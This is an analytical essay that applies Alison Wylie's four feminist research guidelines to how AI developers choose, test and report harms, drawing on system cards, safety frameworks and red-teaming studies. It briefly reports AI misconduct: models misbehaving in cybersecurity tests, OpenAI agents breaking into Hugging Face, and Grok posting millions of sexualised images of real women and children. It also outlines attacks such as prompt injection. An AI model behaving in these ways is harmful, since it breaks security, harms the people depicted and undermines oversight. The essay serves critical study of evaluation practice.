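# Wylie's guidelines for feminist research and the evaluation of AI safety

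## How AI models are tested for harm

The philosopher Alison Wylie compared guides to feminist social research and found that they share four commitments about which questions researchers ask, whose experience they start from, whom they answer to and how they examine their own position. Wylie did not write about AI, but people who test AI models for harm also choose their questions and decide whose experience counts as evidence, so one can ask what the four commitments would require of them.

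An evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or causes when people use it. Many evaluations resemble an exam, with a fixed set of questions (prompts) and a rule for scoring the answers. Red-teaming is a less orderly method in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully to find its faults. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, which reports the tests and their results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, came out on November 17, the day the company released the model. Developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that specify which severe risks they track and what they do when a model reaches a set threshold.

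First-party evaluation is testing by the model's own developer, and third-party evaluation is testing by someone outside it. Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Third-party evaluators also depend partly on developers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, under an unpaid agreement, relying on access to the model and some information that Anthropic provided. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR discloses these arrangements at the top of the page.

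### From a named harm to a release

Before anyone can test whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, someone has to put that risk on a list of harms worth testing for. OpenAI (2026) published one such list in May in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The company looks for "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", including any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property losses, from a single incident. A pathogen released in a city would easily meet this threshold, but slight, separate injuries to a million people would not, however large the total harm. To draw up the list, OpenAI consults its own researchers, academics, independent experts, industry bodies and government agencies. Of these, only the government agencies have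 the job of speaking for the people who would suffer the harm.

The developer then defines the limits of the harm. OpenAI files biological weapons under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks) and divides the category into three tiers. A model reaches the second tier if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI counts only what a novice could do with the model beyond what the same novice could do with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. This baseline is strict because with a 2026 baseline, each new model would only have to stay close to the last one, and a long series of small improvements might never reach the threshold. People at OpenAI chose the year, and they also chose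 to define the second tier by novices and known agents and leave experts with novel agents to the third.

Testers then write or collect prompts. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by a biosecurity organisation outside OpenAI, includes a set of requests for help in evading screening, presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. Whoever writes such requests decides how blunt they are, what language they use and whose voice they are in. OpenAI builds other test sets from real conversations. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it chose cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Such a set is useful for comparing models, but the public cannot use it to work out how often people are harmed.

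The main measure for those conversations is the safe completion rate, the share of responses that OpenAI's own safety policies do not disallow, so OpenAI writes both the test and the rules for passing it. Biology has no comparable set of rules for marking answers. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams work on research problems with the model's help and had graders assess their reports. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the model's system card. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, and 27 of 32 participants said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. The feasibility scores suggest that the model is fairly harmless, but the time saved suggests that it helps considerably,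 and the results do not establish which should count for more.

Developers must judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is the point at which a model could replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons, and the company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks for clarity on "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". OpenAI acknowledges the same difficulty, and its framework provides for "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This approach has some merit, because developers could train a model to stay just under a fixed number, and the number would soon be out of date. OpenAI also reports that, as a precaution, it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it. However, the people who judge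 whether a model has crossed a threshold can also change the threshold. The changes in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include updated thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research.

Developers may still release a model that crosses a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at "High" for biological and chemical capabilities and at "Critical" for cybersecurity, and released it with stronger safeguards. Under its governance framework, OpenAI asks whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, and records a justification informed by its internal Safety Advisory Group and, where available, by outside experts. Developers can also release the same model with different levels of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two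 are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

SecureBio reports that it received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. An early variant, running without its outer layer of filters, rarely refused the screening-evasion requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and the model was on sale on November 17. Third-party testing led the developer to fix a weakness before launch, as one would hope, but the weakness involved a harm that both parties had already agreed to look for.

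### Red-teaming and the picture of an attacker

Many tests of AI models, including screening-evasion prompts, are built around a malicious user, and the history of red-teaming helps to explain why. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of practitioners, traces the method to military war-gaming. A red team played the enemy to expose weaknesses in a plan and challenge the assumptions of the institution that had made it. Computer security specialists then adopted the method, using red teams to simulate break-ins. AI developers took it from computer security, along with a view of harm as something that hostile actors inflict.

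Developers now red-team in several ways. In manual red-teaming, people write the attacks. Anthropic engages crowd workers through data-work platforms for adversarial testing, among other tasks, and OpenAI takes some of its challenging cases from human red-teamers. A person can follow a hunch and find a kind of failure that nobody had listed, but people work slowly, which limits how many attacks they can try.

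Automated red-teaming uses one model to attack another. OpenAI used attacker models, including GPT-Red, to produce a fixed set of adversarial prompts. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, to check that GPT-6 Astra had not merely learned to resist one particular attacker. Other automated attackers converse with the model and change tactics based on its replies. For these attackers, OpenAI reports a worst-case score, in which the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts.

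A worst-case score can look very different from an average. If a model withstands each attack with probability *p* and the attacks are independent, it withstands all *n* with probability *p*ⁿ. OpenAI reports an average success rate of 99.79% for the defending model on a test in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in third-party content, such as a web page that the model reads. At that rate, a hundred independent attempts would all fail about 81% of the time, and a thousand would all fail about 12% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are rough, but a reader who sees only the average could easily be too reassured.

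Expert red-teaming relies on people who know the field where the harm would occur. A crowd worker can see that a model has answered a question about a virus, but judging whether the answer would work may take a virologist. Expert time is expensive, and OpenAI uses it largely to check the results of its more scalable tests.

Picturing an attacker works well for biological weapons but poorly for other harms. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a finding by Hofmann and colleagues that language models assigned lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgments to speakers of African-American English than to speakers of Standard American English. This kind of harm can occur without an attacker, when people write as they normally do. On this view, prompts, categories and metrics partly determine what a developer will later count as harm. Widely used datasets support this. In AdvBench, a set of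 500 adversarial strings, harm means a breach of the model's safety constraints, whereas HarmBench is based on a standard list of harms that includes violence, hate and self-harm.

The criticism does not apply to everything developers now do. OpenAI tests conversations about self-harm in which the danger is not clear from any single message, and it runs separate tests for users under 18 that cover subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance. At least some of the hypothetical users in these tests are in trouble rather than hostile.

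### What a developer reports

Tests for catastrophic risk assess whether a model could contribute to mass death or enormous damage. They mainly cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Social-impact evaluation measures effects on people and society, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, labour conditions and environmental cost. Anthropic's recent system cards contain a good deal of catastrophic-risk testing and some social-impact evaluation. The cards for versions 5.1 and 5.2, of September and November 2026, have the same chapter order, and the contents list of the 5.1 card gives a sense of the proportions.

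| Chapter of the 5.1 card | Main subjects | Pages (about) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic's frontier safety framework) | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, risk from misaligned models | 31 |
| Cyber | Finding and exploiting software flaws, safeguards | 14 |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | Harmful requests, child safety, self-harm, disordered eating, bias, elections | 18 |
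| Agentic safety | Misuse of agents, influence campaigns, malicious instructions | 13 |
| Alignment | Misleading users, honesty, evading safeguards | 49 |
| Model welfare | The model's apparent preferences and distress | 27 |
| Capabilities | Coding, science, professional work | 40 |

In its assessment of catastrophic risks, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon, but fell short of CB-2. It rated the risk from automated AI research as low. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from very low to low, after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

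Results on ordinary harms were mixed. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic gives about seven pages to political bias, social bias and elections combined, roughly a quarter of what it gives to the model's welfare. Page counts are a crude measure, since a simple result needs little room. It is harder to explain why the contents list has no heading for privacy or environmental impact. In the one paragraph on labour, Anthropic commits to using platforms that believe in fair pay and safe workplaces for crowd workers, but it reports no measurements.

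The two kinds of test differ most in what the developer must do after a bad result. OpenAI's governance framework sets out four risk categories: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Discrimination is not among them, so the framework has no risk tier for bias. OpenAI does mention a "safety bar" for its models' behaviour, and it may well hold back or repair a model that does badly on bias, but the framework does not oblige it to. Manipulation does not fit neatly with either kind of test. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers to monitor for manipulation after release. Anthropic found that a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range of its second manipulation tier, but classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy and the targets were simulated people.

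Even where a threshold exists, informed readers dispute how a developer applies it. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered its threshold for automated AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up such research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

Developers have good reasons to keep many of these decisions in-house. They know their models best, and some of the biology would be dangerous to publish. But these reasons don't show that developers alone should decide what counts as a harm, or how much of it other people should bear. It remains an open question who should make these choices and to whom they should answer.

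## Wylie's four guidelines and the theory behind them

Feminist researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had to explain how careful people could overlook so much. Anthropologists who studied hunting societies, for example, recorded small game as "hunted" when a man caught it and as "gathered" when a woman did. When ethnographers began to follow the women, they learned that foraging supplied as much as 70% of the group's diet in some regions. *Feminist Philosophy of Science* (Wylie, 2012) reviews many such cases and observes that the critics often targeted competent, even excellent, research. The anthropologists missed part of the evidence because of the categories they used, not because they faked anything. Wylie's guidelines came out of a long argument over how to deal with this problem.

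### From "feminist science" to "doing science as a feminist"

Testing hypotheses more strictly does not help if all of them rest on the same mistake. For example, researchers can use impeccable methods to pick the best of five explanations when all five wrongly assume that men provided the food. Some feminists therefore blamed the methods themselves. They argued that surveys and statistics made researchers fit women's lives into categories that men had created, and that feminists needed a science of their own, perhaps one based on long interviews.

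In 1987 the philosophers Sandra Harding and Helen Longino both argued against this idea. Wylie agrees with them in *Archaeology and Critical Feminism of Science* (Wylie, Koide and colleagues, 2014), a long interview about her work. No method guarantees freedom from bias, and a researcher who relies on interviews can miss a pattern that only shows up in counts. Longino suggested giving up the search for a "feminist science" and asking instead what it means to "do science as a feminist". She expected the answer to vary with the field and the kind of feminist.

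Later experience supports them. In the 1970s Jeanne Altmann changed the study of primates by introducing representative sampling. Observers had tended to record what caught their attention, mostly mating and male fights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Science*, they had overlooked family life and the role of females in the group, and better statistics helped to correct this.

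Wylie's own example comes from the 1980s, when she served on the research committee of an Ontario clinic that gave battered women counselling and referrals but did not run a shelter. The committee found that the clinic's clients closely resembled the average Canadian woman in education, income, employment and number of children. Many people believed that domestic violence happened mainly to poor or immigrant women, but the data behind that belief came largely from shelters and the police. The committee used an ordinary demographic comparison and reached a different answer because most of the clinic's clients had never dealt with a shelter or the police.

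### The four guidelines

Feminist social scientists went on to write many guides to research in their own fields, and Wylie (2007) drew the four commitments from these guides in *Doing Archaeology as a Feminist*. The essay introduces a special issue of an archaeology journal, and Wylie wrote it partly in response to archaeologists who studied gender but wanted no association with feminism. The short names for the commitments (relevance, experience, accountability and reflexivity) follow an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Science*, which Wylie co-wrote.

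The guidelines summarise what many authors share. They are not necessary and sufficient conditions for feminist research, and Wylie distrusts attempts to draw such boundaries. In the interview, Wylie says that anyone who must draw one should use family resemblance, the way relatives look alike without all sharing a single feature. There is therefore no passing score, and a study may follow two of the guidelines closely and neglect the others.

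Each guideline has a weaker and a stronger form. Wylie explicitly distinguishes the two only for accountability and reflexivity. For relevance and experience, readers have to infer the distinction from the range of views and projects in the literature.

Relevance concerns the choice of questions. In the weaker form, researchers address questions that matter to women or, more generally, to people oppressed by gender-structured systems, and they aim for understanding that would help change those conditions. In the stronger, activist form, the research should grow out of a movement and produce strategies for changing the institutions under study. Economists who measured the gap between men's and women's pay would satisfy the weaker form, but to satisfy the stronger one they would also have to work out how employers or legislators could close it.

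The guideline on experience is that researchers should start from the everyday lives of women and others marginalized by conventional gender roles. The sociologist Dorothy Smith set out the idea in the early 1970s. Smith and Alison Griffith later studied how the school day depends on work that schools expect of mothers, such as tutoring and making lunches. A researcher who began from the school's own records could easily miss this work.

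In the weaker form, researchers can use experience as a resource to find gaps in existing work, frame new questions, think of new explanations and judge whether a description is plausible. Margaret DeVault, another sociologist, stopped deleting the "ums" and "you knows" from her interview transcripts when she found that they often marked subjects worth returning to. In the stronger form, women study their own situation and draw their questions from their own concerns, as homeless women who called themselves Roofless Women did in a 1997 project. Wylie holds that experience is "always open to critical scrutiny", and rejects the still stronger view, held by some people, that a person's account of her own experience is beyond challenge.

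Researchers should be accountable to the people they study and to anyone else their research affects. At a minimum, the research should not exploit them. Ideally, researchers share control with the people they study, who help to design the project, collect and analyse the data, and write up the results. The reason is partly moral, but Longino also argues that a research community has better grounds for its conclusions when people with different perspectives can criticise them and get a response.

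Sharing control has drawbacks, however. Wylie recalls a dispute over participatory research in poor countries. Critics objected that it put the work on the communities with the fewest resources to do it. Defenders replied that this was avoidable, and that it happened when bodies such as the World Bank took over the method and scaled it up. Both sides may be right, since a sound method can still go wrong when a large institution adopts it.

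Reflexivity starts from the observation that researchers' interests shape their research. In the weaker form, researchers "state their premises rather than hide them", a phrase Wylie takes from the sociologist Shulamit Reinharz. A paragraph of honest disclosure might be enough. In the stronger form, they must also investigate how their social position, interests and values have shaped the work and its results. Harding calls this "strong objectivity".

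Feminist researchers can also bring assumptions from their own society into their work. In the 1970s, feminist anthropologists set out to study the private, domestic world of women, which earlier ethnographers had ignored. In 1980 Michelle Rosaldo pointed out that the sharp division between private and public was a product of the Euro-American middle class of the late nineteenth century. Her colleagues had been projecting it onto societies where it might not exist.

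Longino adds "methodological provisionalism", the principle that feminists should be ready to revise any of their norms, including all four guidelines, in light of what they learn in practice. For example, if sharing control with research subjects repeatedly produced worse studies and exhausted volunteers, researchers would have reason to change how they practise accountability. Longino keeps one "bottom line" that any revision must meet: the norms should prevent gender from "being disappeared".

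This requires researchers only to keep asking whether gender makes a difference, and the answer may be that it doesn't, so it is less dogmatic than it sounds. Wylie describes a hypothetical feminist study of welfare policy which finds that race, age or immigration status matters more to the women than their gender does, and she would count that finding as a success.

### Situated knowledge and epistemic advantage

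Wylie uses standpoint theory, a body of feminist work on how social position affects what people know, to explain why the guidelines could make research more accurate as well as fairer. Many philosophers regarded the theory as discredited by the time she defended it in her 2012 presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association. Her version rests on three theses, each stronger than the one before.

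The generic situated knowledge thesis holds that people's histories, circumstances and relationships inevitably affect what they know and how they interpret it, so there is no "view from nowhere". On its own, this is a fairly mild claim. It would explain, for example, why a plumber and a tax lawyer notice different things about a house.

According to the systemic situated knowledge thesis, power hierarchies of gender, race and class affect knowledge in patterned ways, because they affect the work people do, whom they deal with and what training they get. Wylie borrows an example from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins. Black women who worked as domestic servants in white households often understood their employers far better than their employers understood them. They needed this understanding to keep their jobs, and they could gain it because employers carried on their private lives in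 front of them as though they were not there.

The thesis of epistemic advantage holds that people at the bottom of such a hierarchy may know some things better than people at the top. Those at the bottom may have evidence that others never encounter, or the skill to interpret it, or they may belong to a tradition with its own knowledge. Someone who has to live by two sets of norms may also notice assumptions that people who have known only one set take for granted. Each advantage is limited to particular questions, so a servant who knows how a household really runs may still have no special insight into its tax affairs.

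Critics have often read standpoint theory as claiming much more. A common reading is that it assumes social groups have essences, so that all women share a way of thinking. Some early work encouraged this reading. Evelyn Fox Keller argued in 1978 that boys, raised mainly by women, form their identity by separating themselves from their mothers, and that this helps explain why people associate science with masculine detachment. She later contrasted this detachment with the way the geneticist Barbara McClintock immersed herself in her maize plants. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould replied that plenty of successful male scientists worked the same way as McClintock.

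Wylie agrees that the psychological theory was too crude, but does not accept that standpoint theory needs it. Following the philosopher Linda Alcoff, she argues that a social category can have vague boundaries, a history and a very mixed membership and still make a systematic difference to people's lives. This seems right, since we can think that tenants know things about damp that landlords do not without believing that all tenants share an essence.

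The other common reading is that being oppressed automatically makes people know better. Wylie rejects this too, and says it is hard to find a standpoint theorist who ever held it. Oppression also deprives people of knowledge. The philosopher Uma Narayan pointed out that oppressed people may see a system's effects clearly but lack the education to analyse where it came from or how it persists.

In the 2012 address, Wylie therefore treats it as an open empirical question whether social position makes a difference in a given case, and whether that difference is an advantage. She is less cautious in the 2014 interview, where she says that the burden of proof should fall on those who deny any systematic effect. The earlier position is easier to defend, because even if it is reasonable to presume that people's lives affect what they know, a researcher cannot infer from this who knows more about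 the question at hand.

### Why a standpoint is achieved

Wylie uses "standpoint" to mean a critical awareness of the social conditions in which people produce knowledge and decide whose knowledge counts. A person can have situated knowledge without having a standpoint. Wylie quotes the political theorist Kathi Weeks, for whom a standpoint is "achieved, not given". Membership of a group may give people the experience they start from, but they still have to reflect on it and test it, usually together.

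The history of sexual harassment shows how much work this can take. Women experienced it long before there was a term for it, and without the term it was hard to complain, or even to see that other women had the same complaint. Wylie discusses the case of Carmita Wood, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker had made well known. Wood and women like her had to compare their experiences, find the pattern and name it before researchers could measure how common it was. Many activists of the period described a "shock of recognition" on learning that something they thought had happened only to them was widespread.

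Wylie also found a case in which people seem to have become interested in gender without becoming feminists. In 1989 archaeologists met in Calgary for the first major international conference on the archaeology of gender. Women gave 80% of the papers, although they made up only 36% of the Society for American Archaeology. Wylie expected to find that participants had come because of their feminism. Three-quarters of those who answered her survey were already interested in gender, but more than half of the women and a larger majority of the men did not consider themselves feminists.

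The women's ages suggested another explanation. About 60% of them were between 26 and 40, twice the proportion among the men, so most had built their careers while the share of women in North American archaeology more than doubled. Wylie hypothesizes that they were insiders by profession but outsiders by gender, and that this made them notice assumptions about women that their colleagues took for granted. On this account they drew on situated knowledge, but most of them kept their distance from a feminist standpoint. The survey is consistent with this hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because data on who came and how they described themselves cannot show what first made them doubt the usual picture of the past.

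### The Paleoindian hunters

Wylie's main example of how inequality among researchers can distort their findings comes from a 1993 study of Paleoindian research by the archaeologist Joan Gero. Archaeologists had long described Paleoindians, early inhabitants of the Americas, as specialists in big game, and identified them by the tools and kill sites of people who hunted mammoth and bison. The central puzzle of the field was therefore what happened to Paleoindians when the largest of these animals died out. Either foragers with a broader diet had replaced them, or they had somehow transformed their way of life.

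Gero found that male researchers concentrated on hunting. They made replicas of Clovis points, the finely worked stone points Paleoindians are famous for, and reconstructed methods of hunting and butchering. Women worked mainly on simpler stone tools, such as small blades and flakes, examining them for residues and edge wear. Their results pointed to a varied diet. But other researchers cited women less often than men, even for work on the same material, unless the women had a male co-author. As a result, the field largely overlooked the evidence of foraging.

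If Paleoindians had eaten many kinds of food all along, the disappearance of the mammoth would not have required such a dramatic change, and archaeologists had partly created their field's central puzzle through this omission. Wylie follows Gero in concluding that the whole framework needed rethinking.

This imbalance can arise without anyone intending it. A division of labour gives two groups of researchers different evidence. Colleagues pay more attention to one group, so theories come to rest mainly on its evidence. Those theories then influence which questions look important and which projects get funded, and the imbalance grows. None of this depends on a special female way of knowing. A man who had spent his career on flake tools could presumably have found the same residues, and his colleagues might well have cited his work.

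The case is good evidence that unequal attention to researchers can distort what a field believes, even when each researcher's own work is sound. However, Wylie's account gives no citation counts, so a reader cannot judge the size of the gap. Mammoth hunting is also a more exciting subject than residue on stone flakes, and it may have drawn more attention partly for that reason as well as because men studied it. The comparison between men and women who worked on the same material partly answers this objection. The case also covers only one field, so it cannot show how common the pattern is.

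The case also provides no direct evidence that people who suffer a harm are better at detecting it. The women had an advantage because of the tools they studied, and the Paleoindians were no longer alive to consult. The case is therefore better evidence that institutions should listen to all their researchers than that they should consult the people their research affects.

### From people to machines

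The original guides were meant for research on people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry distinguishes sciences by how far gender enters their subject matter. Gender is part of what sociologists and historians study. Biologists sometimes project it onto things that do not have it, as when they described the egg as passive and the sperm as active. Physicists study things that have no gender. The astrophysicist Meg Urry, who campaigns against sexism in her field, has remarked that "photons have no gender", meaning that sexism in physics is unjust to women but does not distort the physics.

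Wylie thinks this is a mistake and answers it with Gero's mechanism. If women cluster in certain specialities and their colleagues ignore those specialities, the content of the science will suffer whether its subject is photons or people. She concedes that such fields call for "a quite different order of analysis". Her reply also applies only where the clustering and neglect occur, which someone has to check in each field. To make the same argument about AI evaluation, one would need to know who runs which tests and whose results lead a developer to delay or change a model. The number of pages a system card gives to each subject does not show either.

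AI evaluation falls between physics and sociology. A model's ability to break into a particular computer system is close to a physical fact and does not depend on who asks. But the question of whether it judges speakers of African-American English more harshly is as much about people as about software. Even the simplest test involves choices about people, such as who counts as a novice in OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons.

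Pollution is a closer parallel to AI testing than photons are. Wylie cites Gwen Ottinger's study of a community near New Orleans that lived beside petrochemical plants. By convention, experts measured the toxicity of each chemical separately, but the residents were breathing a mixture. Even if every reading was accurate, the residents would not have learned what they needed to know. A tester who scores a chatbot's replies one at a time could similarly miss their combined effect on someone who talks to it every day for a year.

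Relevance and reflexivity apply to AI with little change, because they concern the people who do the research. Researchers choose which harms to measure and have interests of their own, whether they study a village or a language model. The range of people considered must widen, however, from those oppressed by gender-structured systems to any group harmed by an AI system or its testing. This goes beyond the original guidelines but is in the spirit of Wylie's remarks about race, age and immigration status.

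Accountability needs more adjustment. In social research, the people under study are often also the people whom the results affect, so a researcher can be accountable to both groups at once. An AI evaluation studies a machine, and the people it affects are scattered, including crowd workers who write attacks, users, and job applicants who may not know that a model has processed their applications. Wylie's guideline covers all of them because it extends to everyone "affected by the research process and its outcomes". But testers can hardly invite them all to help design a study, so testers need a more definite form of accountability, namely a duty to explain their decisions to particular people who can question those decisions and obtain a response or a remedy.

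The guideline about experience is the hardest to apply to AI safety evaluation. Testers can start from the lives of people whom a model has already misjudged or misled, and much social-impact evaluation could begin there. But no one has lived through an AI-assisted pandemic. People who have worked through an ordinary epidemic may know where hospitals and supply lines fail, but a virologist is better placed to judge whether a model's instructions would actually produce a pathogen. Wylie's view allows for this, because she holds that epistemic advantage depends on the particular question. Consulting members of an affected group also gives testers access to situated knowledge, but does not by itself produce a standpoint.

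Other feminists have written principles specifically for AI. In *Data Feminism for AI* (2024), Lauren Klein and Catherine D'Ignazio restate seven principles from their earlier book on data science, including examining power, considering context and making labour visible, and add two on environmental impact and consent. Their list covers AI research as a whole and names matters, such as labour and the environment, that Wylie's guidelines cover only by implication. In *Towards Feminist Intersectional XAI* (2023), Goda Klumbytė and co-authors write about explainable AI, the effort to make a system's decisions understandable. They argue that explanations should help people, especially marginalised people, evaluate a system critically and respond to it.

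Wylie's guidelines are about how to conduct an inquiry. They are narrower than Klein and D'Ignazio's principles and concern a different task from Klumbytė's. They fit evaluation more closely because evaluation is a kind of inquiry. No published work appears to apply them to AI safety testing, so the application in this report should not be attributed to Wylie.

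## Relevance: which harms are chosen for measurement

Wylie's guideline on relevance asks researchers to choose questions that matter to oppressed people. AI testers make a similar choice when they decide which harms to test for, and the guideline suggests an argument that developers should not make this choice alone:

1. Nobody can test a model for every harm, so someone has to choose.
2. At present, developers choose.
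3. Their criteria tend to leave out harms to people who have little influence over them.
4. A harm that they leave out has no effect on whether they release a model.
5. So the choice should answer to the people who would suffer the harms.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated moral assumption, that people have a right to some say in whether anyone checks for harms to them. Few would deny this right to people who live near a chemical plant, and it is hard to see why AI should be different. The four premises are factual, and some are better supported than others.

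Someone has to choose which harms to measure, because people use the same chatbot for homework, medical worries and job applications, and it can go wrong in a different way in each case.

Developers choose most of the harms that are measured. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles the risks it considers most serious. Under it, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, approves the account of how each harm might come about. Senior management can accept or reject the group's advice on safeguards, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

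Legislators also have some influence over which harms are measured. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, explaining in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would address persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political uses of its tools and investigating misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's reasons unconvincing. A year later "harmful manipulation" appeared as one of the four risk categories in the governance framework, which suggests that the law can lead a developer to restore a harm it had removed.

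### Five criteria and three harms

OpenAI gives a type of capability its closest attention, and ties it to decisions about release, if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal pathway from frontier AI to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: thousands of people could die or suffer "grave injury", or the economic damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars.
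- Net new: without frontier AI, and with the tools of 2021 or so, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or there would be no feasible way to put it right.

Three categories currently qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI has since announced changes to the framework. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that a rewrite was under way. But the changes OpenAI described concern monitoring, alignment and security, and would not widen the range of harms. In September,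 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned that a further framework, for safeguards during training, was in preparation. OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 has the same three categories, so the five criteria still appear to be in force.

The table applies them to three harms. Plausibility here concerns only whether AI could lead to the harm, since the severity row covers the harm's size.

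| Criterion | Help with a biological weapon | Sexual images of real people, made without consent | Small biases repeated across millions of hiring decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Severe | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Net new | Yes, for novices | Arguably | Probably not |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Yes | No |

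Biological weapons are the kind of risk that the criteria suit best, but they are still hard to measure. Testers cannot let a novice build a pathogen, so they use substitutes such as written plans. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 showed how ambiguous such substitutes can be.

The sexual images probably fail only the severity criterion. A tester can measure the risk easily by uploading a photograph, with the subject's permission, and asking the model to undress the person in it. People could already fake such pictures in 2021, but each one took some skill and time, and OpenAI's definition of "net new" takes scale and cost into account. The victim feels the harm at once, and nobody can reliably take back the copies. Whether the images fail on severity depends largely on the meaning of "grave injury". If it includes lasting psychological injury, a few thousand victims would be enough to meet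 the criterion.

Hiring bias is even further from meeting OpenAI's criterion. Suppose a model screens ten million applications, bias changes the result for 1% of them, and each change costs the applicant $5,000. The total is $500 million. To reach $200 billion at the same cost per person, bias would have to change the result for 40 million applicants. Even then, an economist might find little damage to the economy as a whole, because when one applicant loses a job, another usually gets it. Discrimination is wrong largely because of who bears the loss, which OpenAI's criterion ignores because it measures only the loss's size.

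The "net new" criterion raises a different problem because it tends to exclude harms that people already suffer. The criterion makes sense if the aim is to find out what AI adds to existing dangers. But employers discriminated long before 2021, so a model that continues that discrimination adds nothing new by this standard. The people who already suffer most from discrimination seldom have influence over technology companies.

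The criteria also exclude some harms to powerful people, so they do not single out people with little influence. The harm from a model copying a film studio's work, for example, would not meet the severity criterion, but the studio could sue. Leaving a harm off the list matters more to people who have no other way to make a developer act.

The much lower threshold in OpenAI's governance framework would make little difference to the hiring case, because losses must come from a single incident to meet it, and losses from biased hiring build up over years.

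Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026) notes two developers whose frameworks depart from the usual pattern by covering discrimination. Nvidia's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent AI ethics committee for mandatory review. Cohere's covers harm in ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. These examples show that other developers could include discrimination in their frameworks, but not that Nvidia or Cohere tests for it well or has ever held back a model because of it.

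### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women and children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that users asked it to remove clothes, add bikinis and put people in sexual poses. xAI had recently introduced an editing feature that, according to SpaceDaily, worked with prompts as simple as "put her in a bikini". Grok posted the results publicly.

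The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, separately estimated that Grok had shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center also estimated a total for men, women and children. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok had posted over 11 days, and classified them with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The Center classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to the table that accompanies The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. This implies about 3 million sexualised images in all. The Center estimated that some 23,000 of these appeared to show children.

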